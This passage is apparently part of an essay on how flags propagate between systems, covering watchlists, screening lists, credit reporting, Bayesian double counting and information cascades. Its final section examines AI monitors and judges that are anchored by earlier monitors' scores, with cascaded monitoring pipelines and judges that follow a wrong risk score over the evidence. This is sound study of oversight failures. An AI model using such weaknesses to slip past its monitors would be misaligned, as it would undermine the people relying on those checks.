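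| May 2007 | Removed again | Unclear whether other agencies removed her too |
| October 2009 | Added under a secret exception to the usual standard | Sent only to CLASS and TECS |

In February 2006, an official had requested her removal from every system because the FBI had closed its case and found no link to terrorism. The Screening Center took seven months to remove her from the central database. The government has never explained why it sent her name to Canada and Australia just as it was clearing her at home, or why it listed her again in 2007.

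She sued in January 2006. The government fought the suit for years and did not tell her lawyers until May 2013 that she had been put on the No Fly List by mistake. Kelley learned of the mistake in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. Nobody had told him before then, so for almost nine years he had no reason to change how he filled in the form.

In January 2014 the trial judge, William Alsup, ordered the agencies to search their databases for anything that came from Kelley's form. They had to delete it or add a correction in the same paragraph, then swear that they had done so. Alsup reasoned that correcting the central database would not remove data that the Center had already exported. For instance, the State Department ran CLASS separately, so a bad entry could stay there long after the source was corrected. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance with the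 Court's January 14, 2014 Order* (2014) followed three months later, with sworn declarations from the FBI, the Screening Center, the National Counterterrorism Center and the Departments of State and Homeland Security.

The correction came too late to undo much of what had happened. Ibrahim had been unable to return to Stanford while an adviser and friend there was very ill. In 2009 a visa officer had refused her permission to attend her own court case and written "(Terrorist)" on the form. She could not attend the trial in 2013 either, and the Ninth Circuit noted in 2019 that she still had not been able to return to the United States.

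Kelley's four misplaced ticks did not cause all of this. Alsup read the classified information behind the later visa refusals and found that it was different from Kelley's nomination and, if accurate, justified the refusals. The government accepted that Ibrahim had never been a threat, but the law also bars some people who pose none, such as certain relatives of people it excludes. Even the first revocation might still have happened if Kelley had completed the form correctly, because he had meant to send her name to CLASS. A correct form would have prevented her arrest, but she could have kept her visa only if someone had asked why the FBI was interested in her.

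Her elder daughter, Raihan Mustafa Kamal, missed a flight to the trial because information was lost in another message. Kamal is a US citizen, but her details matched a watchlist record in a category that concerns foreigners' right to enter. Border officials noticed within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen. But the email that reached the airline had the subject line "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST", even though its text asked staff only to phone when she checked in. Officials corrected her record the next day. A busy airline employee may reasonably read that subject line as an instruction to stop the passenger, so an email asking staff to help verify someone's citizenship should say so in its subject line.

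### A flag for a man who may not exist

Companies also search official lists, and may use them for decisions the lists were not intended for. *The Other Sean Byrne Doesn't Exist* (Byrne, 2026) is a first-person account of being mistaken for someone listed in the US government's Consolidated Screening List, a search tool that combines several lists of people and firms subject to trade restrictions. As Byrne quotes it, the tool's only entry for a Sean Byrne gives an address in Drumcliffe, in the Irish county of Sligo, but no birth date, middle name or passport number. The Commerce Department added the entry to an export control list in July 2009, and will presumptively refuse any application for a licence to export to this person.

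The entry came from the prosecution of Mac Aviation, an Irish company that US prosecutors accused of illegally supplying American aircraft parts to Iran. Byrne writes that a father and son ran it from a cottage and invented employees to make it look bigger. Prosecutors charged "Sean Byrne" in 2009 as its commercial manager. In a new 2010 indictment, they dropped him as a defendant and described the name as an alias used by one or more of the conspirators. The export entry was still there in 2026.

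The real Byrne says he has never lived in Sligo and has no connection with the company. Nasdaq once stopped him from selling shares because of the match, then allowed the sale after he sent more proof of his address. The courier DHL asked for his passport before delivering a satellite dish pole, and again before delivering a hat. In 2026 Apple refused him access to the service that developers use to publish apps, saying that he "fully matches one or more restricted parties". Apple already had his passport. He sent his driving licence and pointed out that his address was different, but had received no reply when he published his account in August.

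Byrne is the only source here for how the companies behaved, and Apple may have had reasons that it didn't share with him. The three companies also used the list differently. Shipping a pole from California to Ireland is an export, so DHL used the list for its proper purpose but flagged the wrong man. Apple's case is less clear, because US export rules cover software as well as goods. Nasdaq's check was the furthest from the flag's original purpose, because selling shares has nothing to do with exporting aircraft parts.

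A flag on an invented person is especially likely to affect the wrong people, because the conspirators can stop using the name but people born with it are left with it. Byrne recalls a similar case from 2006, when the American television programme *60 Minutes* brought together twelve men named Robert Johnson, all of whom had trouble boarding flights. The Robert Johnson on the list was an alias of a man convicted over a bomb plot in Toronto, and airline staff had only the name to check.

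Agencies have good reason to record an alias, since a criminal may use it again. They should record it in the real suspect's entry, with that suspect's birth date and address, rather than as a separate person. A company that finds the name can then see whose alias it is. The entry should also state its purpose in terms a clerk can apply, such as "export licences only", so that a stockbroker who finds it knows it doesn't apply to a sale of shares.

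### When spreading the flag is the penalty

In China, courts deliberately pass flags to organisations that had no part in the original dispute. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published a list of people and companies that fail to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt they can afford. In January 2016, 44 government and other bodies signed an agreement to act on the list, for example when deciding on loans, public contracts and senior posts in companies. People on the list also cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. The restrictions are meant to make daily life inconvenient enough that the debtor pays.

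Spread of this kind is easier to defend than the spread of Ibrahim's flag, because a court has already ruled against the debtor, who can usually end the restrictions by paying. Prompt removal is also essential, because a restriction has no purpose once the debt is paid. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2017, a court must delete the entry within three working days of payment. That deadline applies to the court's own list, so if a bank works from a stored copy, the debtor stays barred there until the bank updates it.

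### One wrong code in millions of files

A *furnisher* is a lender or other firm that reports on its customers to credit bureaus, the American term for credit reference agencies. In March 2020 Congress suspended payments on student loans held by the Education Department and required furnishers to report each suspended payment as if the borrower had made it. In May one furnisher, Great Lakes Educational Loan Services, instead reported the loans as deferred, a status meaning that the borrowers had chosen to stop paying. Albanese (2021) writes in *Big Data & Big Errors* that the credit scores of as many as five million people fell. A senior official at the department called the reporting an error.

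Scoring programs counted deferments, which are permitted pauses in payments, against these borrowers and lowered their scores. Other lenders could then read the lower scores as a warning, although Great Lakes had not accused the borrowers of anything. Furnishers generally send the bureaus a monthly electronic file in a standard format, with a status code for each loan, so one wrong rule in a furnisher's software can put the same wrong code on every borrower. If Great Lakes reported to all three national bureaus, five million borrowers would mean 15 million wrong entries, not counting the different scores that lenders calculate from them.

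An error this large is at least easy to notice. The federal consumer finance regulator received many complaints, whereas a single borrower with a wrong code might have spent months trying to convince anyone. The error also has a single cause, so the furnisher can send a corrected file instead of settling five million separate disputes. Albanese, a lawyer who brings credit reporting cases, argues that furnishers often correct individual complaints without looking for the cause. As he describes US law, a borrower generally can't sue a furnisher that corrects an error within 30 days of a dispute, however much harm the error has already done. That gives furnishers little reason to check their files before sending them.

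The check would take little work. A program could compare each month's file with the previous one and hold it back if the number of loans with any given status had changed by more than, say, a fifth. When millions of loans became deferred in a single month, the program would have held the file until a person had looked at it. Bureaus and any other system that receives flags in bulk could run the same test on arrival.

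### Choosing how to share

People who set up a flag exchange have to decide where to keep the records and when recipients consult them. They can have recipients copy the records, look them up live, or use a *central list* whose operator also judges every possible match, as the Screening Center does when a police officer calls.

| | Central list with central checking | Copied lists | Live lookup |
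|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because a person compares each case | Fastest, and works without a connection | Fast while the connection works |
| Spread of a wrong entry | Reaches whoever asks, though the checker may catch it | Reaches every recipient, including those that never need it | Reaches only those that ask about that subject |
| Correction | The keeper changes one record | Every recipient has to change its copy | The keeper changes one record, and the next query returns the new version |
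| What a single failure can stop | Every decision that needs a check, if the centre closes or has too many calls | Very little, though recipients may work from old data | Every decision that needs an answer |

Real systems mix these designs, sometimes without their users noticing. A police officer's query searches entries that the Screening Center has exported to the FBI's crime information system, although it feels like a live lookup. Only the phone call reaches the Center. The Department of Homeland Security keeps what GAO calls a synchronized copy of the watchlist, from which its own agencies and the regional intelligence centres receive records. Synchronising passes on corrections as well as new entries, which removes much of the disadvantage of copying, as long as each later recipient also synchronises its copy.

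That condition is hard to meet when there are many copies. Alsup's order named ten databases and lists. Suppose that each of ten systems processes a deletion correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Four in ten corrections would then leave the flag in at least one system, even though each operator could truthfully report that its deletions nearly always work. Raising each system's reliability to 99% would cut this share to about one in ten.

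Live lookup avoids the problem but creates others. If the connection fails, recipients must either let everyone through or stop everyone, and they should decide which before it happens. The choice is harder for an airline with a full departure hall than for a phone company, which can ask a customer to come back tomorrow. The keeper of the list also learns from each query who is applying for what, and where. This hardly matters for a list of stolen credit cards, but a government that receives a query for every job application would learn a great deal about people it has no reason to suspect.

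For most purposes, it is best to screen against a copy and then query the source before acting on a match. This requires few queries if the matching is good. The imaginary company that screened a million applicants by name and approximate birth date had 49 matches, so it would need 49 queries, and the other applicants' details would never leave its own computers. Matching by name alone would require about a thousand queries.

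Such a check catches flags that the originator has withdrawn. It would not have helped the real Sean Byrne, whose namesake is still on the government's list, or removed the warning that the State Department wrote in CLASS on its own authority. A recipient should also ask the source what the flag is based on and which decisions it is for. If nobody there can answer, as when the visa office couldn't find out why the FBI was investigating the people in its stack, the flag is too weak to justify revoking a visa.

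## Weighing a flag that another system raised

Helen Marsh's three flags all came from one car sale, so together they were no stronger evidence than the first alone. A receiving system that counts them separately can go from mild suspicion to near certainty without any new evidence.

### What one flag is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999 that a given customer is a fraudster. A flag multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, L, which is how much more often the flag appears on people who deserve it than on people who don't:

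posterior odds = prior odds × L

The imaginary detector that flagged 90% of fraudsters and 1% of honest customers has an L of 90. One flag from it raises the odds of fraud to 90/999, or about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%.

Now other systems repeat the flag. A recipient that treats each repetition as new evidence multiplies by 90 every time, so a flag counted k times gives odds of

(1/999) × 90ᵏ

| Times the recipient counts the flag | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
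|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 89% |
| 3 | 730 | 99.9% |

If the later flags are copies, the correct probability of fraud is 8% in every row. That detector flagged 999 honest customers, and a recipient that treated a single copy as confirmation would assign each of them an 89% probability of being a fraudster.

Bayes' rule handles a copied flag correctly when the second flag's likelihood ratio is calculated *among people who already have the first*. All of those people have the copy, whether or not they are honest, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

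### Sources that are partly independent

Many sources are only partly independent. For example, a second bank might have its own, equally good detector but copy the first bank's flag in some cases.

| Share of cases in which the second bank copies | Fraudsters with the first flag who get the second | Honest people with the first flag who get the second | L of the second flag | Probability of fraud after both |
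|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 89% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 2% | 45 | 80% |
| 10% | 91% | 10.9% | 8.3 | 43% |
| 50% | 95% | 50.5% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 8% |

If a second system copies the first system's flag in one case out of ten, the second flag loses most of its value as evidence. A good detector rarely flags honest people on its own, so even occasional copying accounts for most of the honest people who carry both flags.

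Two systems can also make the same mistake without one copying the other. If both banks' programs had examined the stolen money that paid for Marsh's car, both would probably have flagged her. Copies of one AI model may likewise share its faults. The best way to check for shared mistakes is to look at people whom the first system flagged and an investigation later cleared, and count how many the second system had also flagged.

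A check that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose the second bank runs its own independent check on a flagged customer and finds nothing. Since 10% of fraudsters pass the check, compared with 99% of honest people, the odds of fraud fall by a factor of about ten, and the probability drops from 8% to 0.9%. A database that stores only flags has no record of this clean result.

When two systems have built on the same flag and then added findings of their own, there is an exact way to combine them. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, gives it for networks of sensors: multiply the two beliefs, then divide by whatever they have in common. Say the second bank and the insurer both start from the first bank's flag, at odds of 0.09, and each then finds something new that triples the odds to 0.27. The combined odds are

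0.27 × 0.27 / 0.09 = 0.81

or a probability of 45%. A recipient that treated the two reports as unrelated would arrive at about 99%.

The division is possible only if the recipient knows what the two reports share. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) illustrates this with a network of five members. The third and fourth have each used estimates from the first and second, so the fifth adds the two later estimates and subtracts the two original ones. If the fifth has no link to the second, it lacks one of the estimates it needs to subtract and cannot make an exact correction. Marsh's landlord was in the same position because he had never heard of her bank.

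People often fail to correct for repeated information even when they know enough to do so. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave subjects signals that partly repeated one another. On a scale where 0 means a correct answer and 1 means treating every signal as new, the median score was 0.68. The median was still 0.65 in a version that paid nearly twice as much, but it was zero in a simpler version. Care and motivation therefore seem to matter less than how complicated the evidence looks.

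*Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* reports something similar for legal evidence. People who had to weigh a large body of testimony in their heads overvalued the redundant parts, but they stopped doing so when they assessed the same evidence one detail at a time. A form for reviewing flags could therefore put the question "Does this flag rest on the same event as an earlier one?" before the overall rating.

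### How sensible recipients copy a mistake

Recipients can also reach the wrong conclusion even when they reason correctly. In an *information cascade*, each decision-maker sees what earlier ones decided but not their evidence, and rationally copies them even when its own evidence suggests otherwise. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and their model fits a series of firms deciding whether to accept a doubtful applicant.

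Suppose half of such applicants are dishonest and each firm's own check is right 70% of the time. The first firm's check comes back bad, so it refuses the applicant. The second firm refuses if its check is also bad. If its check is clean, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. Now suppose the second firm also refuses, and the third firm's check is clean.

The first refusal multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second refusal is weaker evidence because it may have been a coin toss. A dishonest applicant would get it 85% of the time and an honest one 65%, a ratio of 1.31. The third firm's clean check multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Altogether,

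2.33 × 1.31 × 0.43 ≈ 1.31

The applicant is still more likely dishonest than not, so the third firm is right to refuse even though its own check suggests otherwise. But it would have refused whatever its check had found, so its refusal gives the fourth firm no information about the applicant. The fourth firm and every firm after it are in the same position as the third, so even a thousand refusals are no stronger evidence than the first two, which put the odds of dishonesty at about 3 to 1.

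When a single firm working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer. The crowd therefore does hardly any better than one firm, although pooling a thousand independent checks would almost always give the right answer.

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can break it. If someone publishes a clean result from one more check, even one that is right only 65% of the time, the odds fall from 3.05 to 1.64. A firm whose own check is clean will now accept the applicant, and one whose check is bad will refuse, so decisions again reveal what each firm's check found. In another of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, each check is right 75% of the time and the 1,000th decision-maker is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. Releasing an average of ten public signals over those thousand decisions raises that figure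 to 98%.

However, somebody has to release the signal to other firms. The sale papers for Marsh's car would have persuaded most firms, but only her first bank saw them. An applicant whom every lender refuses also can't prove them wrong by repaying a loan.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives a starker example with two neighbouring restaurants. People start with a very slight preference for restaurant A, and 99 out of 100 then receive a private hint that B is better. If the one person with a hint for A chooses first, the second person's hint for B only cancels it out, so the second person follows the initial preference and also chooses A. Everyone after them is in the same position, and all 100 end up at A. Banerjee shows that people may do better if they agree in advance that the first few will choose without seeing anyone else's choice. In a flag exchange, the first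 few recipients would reach their verdicts without seeing any other system's verdict. Sharing the evidence rather than the verdict also helps, because contrary findings can then accumulate until they outweigh the early ones.

### How engineers handle double counting

Engineers who combine estimates from many sensors use the term *data incest* for counting the same information twice. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives the formula for multiplying neighbours' beliefs as if they were independent and labels it "WRONG!" In a network of self-driving cars, one car might send its estimate of a pedestrian's position to another and later get it back. If the first car treats the returned estimate as a second sighting, it becomes more confident without any new observation. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that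 such networks exchange so much data that tracking which sensor contributed what soon becomes impossible.

*Covariance intersection* is a way to combine estimates safely without knowing how much they overlap. Each estimate comes with a variance, P, which measures its uncertainty. For independent estimates of a single quantity, engineers add the reciprocals of the variances:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Two estimates with a variance of 1 then give a combined variance of 0.5, which is too confident if one is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives the estimates weights that add up to 1:

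1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where ω is between 0 and 1. The combined variance is now 1, so two reports of equal quality provide no more certainty than one.

As Ahmed shows, this is a special case of a more general rule that also works for yes-or-no questions. For flags, it becomes

combined odds = (odds from A)^ω × (odds from B)^(1 − ω)

If two systems each report an 8% chance of fraud, the combined estimate is also 8%, no matter how many copies of a flag their reports are based on. Information that the two reports share is counted exactly once, whatever the weight ω.

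The rule gives too little weight to real confirmation. If the two flags were independent, the probability should be 89%, but the rule still gives 8%. The result can be worse when only one source has investigated. Suppose one bank investigates and finds evidence that raises the probability of fraud to 50%, while another has done nothing and reports the base rate of 0.1%. Equal weights give 3%, which discards most of what a sound investigation found. When the rule combines estimates of physical position, it can still benefit from two sources, because one car may be better at judging distance and another at judging direction. Flags about a single yes-or-no question don't allow this benefit. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation, and gives this as a reason to measure the correlation.

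Covariance intersection is therefore best as a fallback. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises engineers to share how far new measurements differ from what they expected, rather than complete conclusions, and to use covariance intersection when that isn't enough. Either way, they should keep comparing their actual errors with the uncertainty they claimed. Members of a flag exchange can likewise send only what they have found themselves, not a risk score that includes everyone else's flags. They should also follow up a sample of the people they rated 89% likely to be fraudsters. If only a fifth are, the sources probably overlap more, or the detectors are less accurate, than anyone assumed.

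### When a flag seems to confirm itself

A flag also affects how hard people look for further evidence. Suppose a bank has 1,000 flagged customers and 1,000 unflagged ones, and 5% of each group have given a false address. The bank reviews 800 flagged customers and 100 unflagged ones, and finds 40 false addresses in the first group and five in the second. A manager may conclude that the flags work well because the bank found eight times as many problems among flagged customers. If the bank then divides next year's 900 reviews in proportion to what it found, it will again review 800 flagged customers and 100 unflagged ones, and can expect the same result. Dividing the number of false addresses found by the number of reviews reveals the mistake, since the rate is 5% in both groups.

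*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. The model is an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the area it stands for, and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they also add another ball of the same colour. Police find crimes only where they patrol, so an area that gets more patrols also gets more balls.

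If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols in the urn model depends on the starting mix of balls and on early luck, and the police never learn that the areas are alike. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second, although its fair share is about 52%. In a simulation using drug-use figures for Oakland, California, the busiest area should have received 56.7% of the patrols it shared with the second busiest, but its share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

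The remedy is to give less weight to crimes discovered where police patrol more. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. With this change, the simulated patrols settled near the correct shares. The correction relies on patrols finding crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail where they don't.

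The direction of the bias also depends on local data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both in predictive software and in the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier study of Oakland had found the reverse.

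The same loop can affect people on a watchlist, because agencies may add what they learn from each encounter to the person's record. An innocent traveller whom officers stop at every border will have a thicker file than one they never stop. A recipient should therefore ask how many searches were made and what each of them found.

### When to trust someone else's flag

Recipients should still take outside flags into account. Even the flag that is wrong eleven times out of twelve raises the probability of fraud about 80-fold, and few other facts about an applicant are as informative. Ignoring flags is also expensive. If an investigation costs £50 and always finds the truth, a bank that investigated all 100,000 of its customers would spend £5 million to find 100 fraudsters, or £50,000 each. Investigating only the 1,089 flagged customers would cost about £54,000 and find 90 of the fraudsters,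 at roughly £600 each.

Those figures support using a flag to decide whom to investigate. Acting on the flag without an investigation requires comparing the loss that the action would prevent with the harm it would do to an innocent person. At odds of 1 to 11, the loss has to be more than 11 times the harm. Holding a suspicious £5,000 transfer for a day easily passes this test if the delay costs an honest customer £50. Closing the customer's account usually fails it, because an honest person may lose access to their wages and find that other banks turn them away.

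Deferring to the originator makes most sense when it has evidence that the recipient cannot obtain, or is clearly better at judging it. A phone company has no access to a bank's payment records, and asking the customer the same questions would add little. But deference has a drawback for later recipients. In the cascade model, all the other firms copy the first if it is even slightly more accurate than they are. Everyone after the second firm would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate, because the second would then use its own evidence. A recipient that defers should say so in anything it passes on, so that nobody counts its agreement as a second opinion.

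To judge how much weight a flag deserves, a recipient needs to know which original flag and event it came from, so that it can group copies together. It also needs to know what each later system checked for itself, including checks that found nothing, and how thoroughly that system searched. Finally, it needs the originator's error rates, measured on people like those the recipient is screening, because an L of 90 among a bank's customers may be much lower among applicants for a flat. If the sender cannot provide the first two, the recipient should count all the flags that might share an origin as one. If the error rates are also missing, the recipient has no basis for estimating how likely the flag is to be correct, and should use it only to decide whom to check.

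## AI monitors that see an earlier monitor's verdict

A recipient can discount a flag that it knows is a copy. But when an AI judge reads an earlier flag and then examines the case itself, its verdict reflects both the flag and its own assessment, and nobody can tell from the verdict how much each contributed. Psychologists call the influence of an earlier number *anchoring*. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe the classic demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

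### Where an earlier score gets in

Developers often run several monitors in sequence because careful ones are expensive and none is reliable alone. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour. They measured each model's *miss rate* (the share of misbehaviour it let through) and *false alarm rate* (the share of harmless behaviour it flagged). Models that did well on one generally did worse on the other.

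If a company's AI coding agent sends a file to an unfamiliar internet address and a low-compute detector gives this action a risk score of 0.9, that score can affect every later stage.

| Stage | What it does | How the detector's score gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating agent | Searches the logs and collects evidence | A high score may make it search longer or look for different things |
| AI judge | Reads the evidence, then gives a verdict and reasons | The score is in its instructions, or the evidence hints at it |
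| Fixed rules | Block or report actions above a set score | The rules read the score directly, whatever the judge thinks |
| Human reviewer | Decides the cases that reach a person | The score and the verdict look like two opinions that agree |

A detector can avoid influencing the judge if its score only determines which cases the judge receives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. The detector is a *probe*, a small program that reads the internal activity of the AI model it monitors and costs almost nothing to run. It clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash receives the request and a standard instruction, but not the score. Flash had to read only about 8% of requests. The combination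 made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, though the difference was within the margin of error, and cost about a fiftieth as much. *StepShield* (2026) describes a similar chain for AI agents, in which a cheap guard settled 74% of the agents' steps and sent the rest to an AI judge.

### What a visible score does

Kapetanovic and colleagues gave AI judges the same 20 texts under three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking guide. In the second, it was also told that the text was a revision. In the third, it was given all of this plus an attempt number and a score supposedly from an earlier review. Without telling the judges, the researchers had picked that score at random from below 4, the pass mark on a scale of 0 to 5, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. Eight models judged every text 100 times in each condition, at each of four settings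 for how random their answers were. Of these 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

The table compares the condition that included an earlier score with the one that gave no history at all.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
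| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose change could be due to chance. The changes in pass rate for the last two models could also be due to chance. Gemma's average score barely changed, but so many of its scores were close to the pass mark that about one judgment in 17 went from pass to fail. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at −0.05, and was around −0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

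Judges don't always shift their scores in proportion to the earlier score, so a designer can't rely on subtracting the effect. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave the top mark with 93% probability when it saw no history. When it saw an earlier score, it almost always gave a 4, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, the size of the earlier score did matter. Some of the drop may also come from the attempt number, which appeared only alongside the earlier score.

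The direction of the effect also varies between judges. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six AI judges rate the same answers with and without the opinions of six other respondents. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the respondents were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Four other judges did the opposite, and one hardly reacted. A correction that works for one judge could therefore make another worse.

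### When the earlier label is wrong

Tests with random scores show that a judge isn't independent, but a real monitor's score usually contains some information. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore also used 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had put each case into one of three categories. An older AI classifier had got 222 of them wrong and 219 right, and GPT-4.1 judged them again.

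GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it could not see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it could. Telling it only that the case was a revision made almost no difference. For the 219 cases the classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label they had assigned themselves. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these cases correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label it was shown in 17 of them (10.2%).

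Even with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 was not a good checker. It repeated 146 of the classifier's 222 errors, which suggests that the same cases are often hard for both models. Overall, it was right about 215 of the 441 cases, slightly fewer than the classifier.

A weak second opinion can still be useful because its disagreements can help a reviewer find the first monitor's errors. With the labels hidden, GPT-4.1 disagreed with 76 of the classifier's errors and 52 of its correct answers, so a person who reviewed those 128 cases would find 76 errors. With the labels visible, a person who reviewed the disagreements would have found only 41 errors.

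The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, which would presumably have helped it. In normal use, a judge that sees earlier labels might therefore be right more often overall, even though it catches fewer of the first monitor's mistakes. That is a poor trade if the judge's purpose is to catch those mistakes. These effects may also be larger or smaller elsewhere, since the cases came from one company's system and the judge was a 2025 model.

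### Asking the judge to ignore it

The simplest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried warning the judge to disregard earlier scores and revision history and, separately, telling it to work through each criterion before deciding.

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Classifier errors corrected: label hidden → shown | Accuracy on the other 219 cases: no label → wrong label | Correct judgments that became the assigned wrong label |
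|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Disregard earlier labels | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

The warning worked fairly well here. Step-by-step reasoning corrected more of the classifier's errors but also changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones, and the judge still followed wrong labels. Neither instruction helped with numerical scores. For the one summary the researchers tested, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 with no instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. A warning that works on one task may therefore not work on another.

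A stricter procedure makes the judge commit to its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small AI models to compare pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases with the same meaning. The judges first saw false labels saying which kind of program had written each summary, and then the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time after seeing the true labels, and telling them to consider set criteria made little difference. Judges that had to write notes with quotations, and could not change those notes before scoring, reversed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time. They also declared far more ties, which was usually the right answer in this test but would leave many real cases undecided. The paper gives no margins of error for these results.

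### Following the score instead of the facts

Chaughule and colleagues ran a harsher test on the judge in their Bitcoin pipeline. Besides the investigator, the judge and the fixed rule, the pipeline has a detector that scores each transaction, an agent that looks up regulations, and a gate that cancels the judge's flag if the regulations the judge cites don't support it. The fixed rule runs last and flags any transaction linked to a wallet that scores at least 0.90.

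The researchers showed the judge the same evidence with a risk score of 0.10 and then with a score of 0.90. They used 24 cases under an invented policy, 28 money-laundering cases with plainly written facts, and 24 real Bitcoin transactions, which the dataset describes only with unlabelled numbers. They tested both the pipeline's own prompt, which instructed the judge to match its verdict to the risk level, and a neutral prompt that described the score as an uncertain estimate.

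The table shows how many percentage points the share of flagged cases rose when only the score changed. A rise of 100 points means the score alone determined whether a case was flagged. Each cell gives the result for the pipeline's prompt, then for the neutral prompt.

| Judge | Invented policy | Written laundering cases | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the pipeline's usual judge) | 100 / 43 | 96 / 48 | 100 / 57 |
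| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 / 12 | 15 / 5 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 / 15 | 86 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 / 0 | 42 / 10 | 100 / 0 |

The larger models mostly followed the facts when they could read them. On the Bitcoin transactions, every model followed the score completely under the pipeline's prompt. This was partly because they were instructed to, but Llama 70B did the same under the neutral prompt. Qwen 14B never flagged a Bitcoin transaction under that prompt, so its zero in the last column isn't evidence of independence from the score.

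It was reasonable for the judge to defer to the score on those transactions. Given one illicit and one lawful transaction, the detector ranks the illicit one higher about 87% of the time, while the judge sees only columns of numbers and isn't told what they mean. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) also found that an AI model working alone was worse than conventional detectors at sorting money-laundering alerts. The model scored 0.41 on a measure that combines catches and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and 0.59 when it could retrieve evidence for each case.

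But the pipeline's usual judge also deferred to the detector's score when it could read the evidence. On the written laundering cases, the researchers paired clear violations with a score of 0.10 and clearly compliant cases with 0.90. The judge followed the wrong score 96% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen 14B and 16% for Llama 70B. A judge that can't read the evidence should report that and not add a verdict to the detector's flag.

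### Finding out which component decided

Chaughule and colleagues divided the credit for flags among components using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team. Each component's share is the average change in the result when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components.

A hypothetical pipeline flags a case if either the judge or a fixed rule flags it. For one case, the rule always flags it, and the judge alone would flag it 40% of the time.

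| Order in which they join | Judge's credit | Rule's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, then rule | 40 points | 60 points |
| Rule, then judge | 0 points | 100 points |
| Average | 20 points | 80 points |

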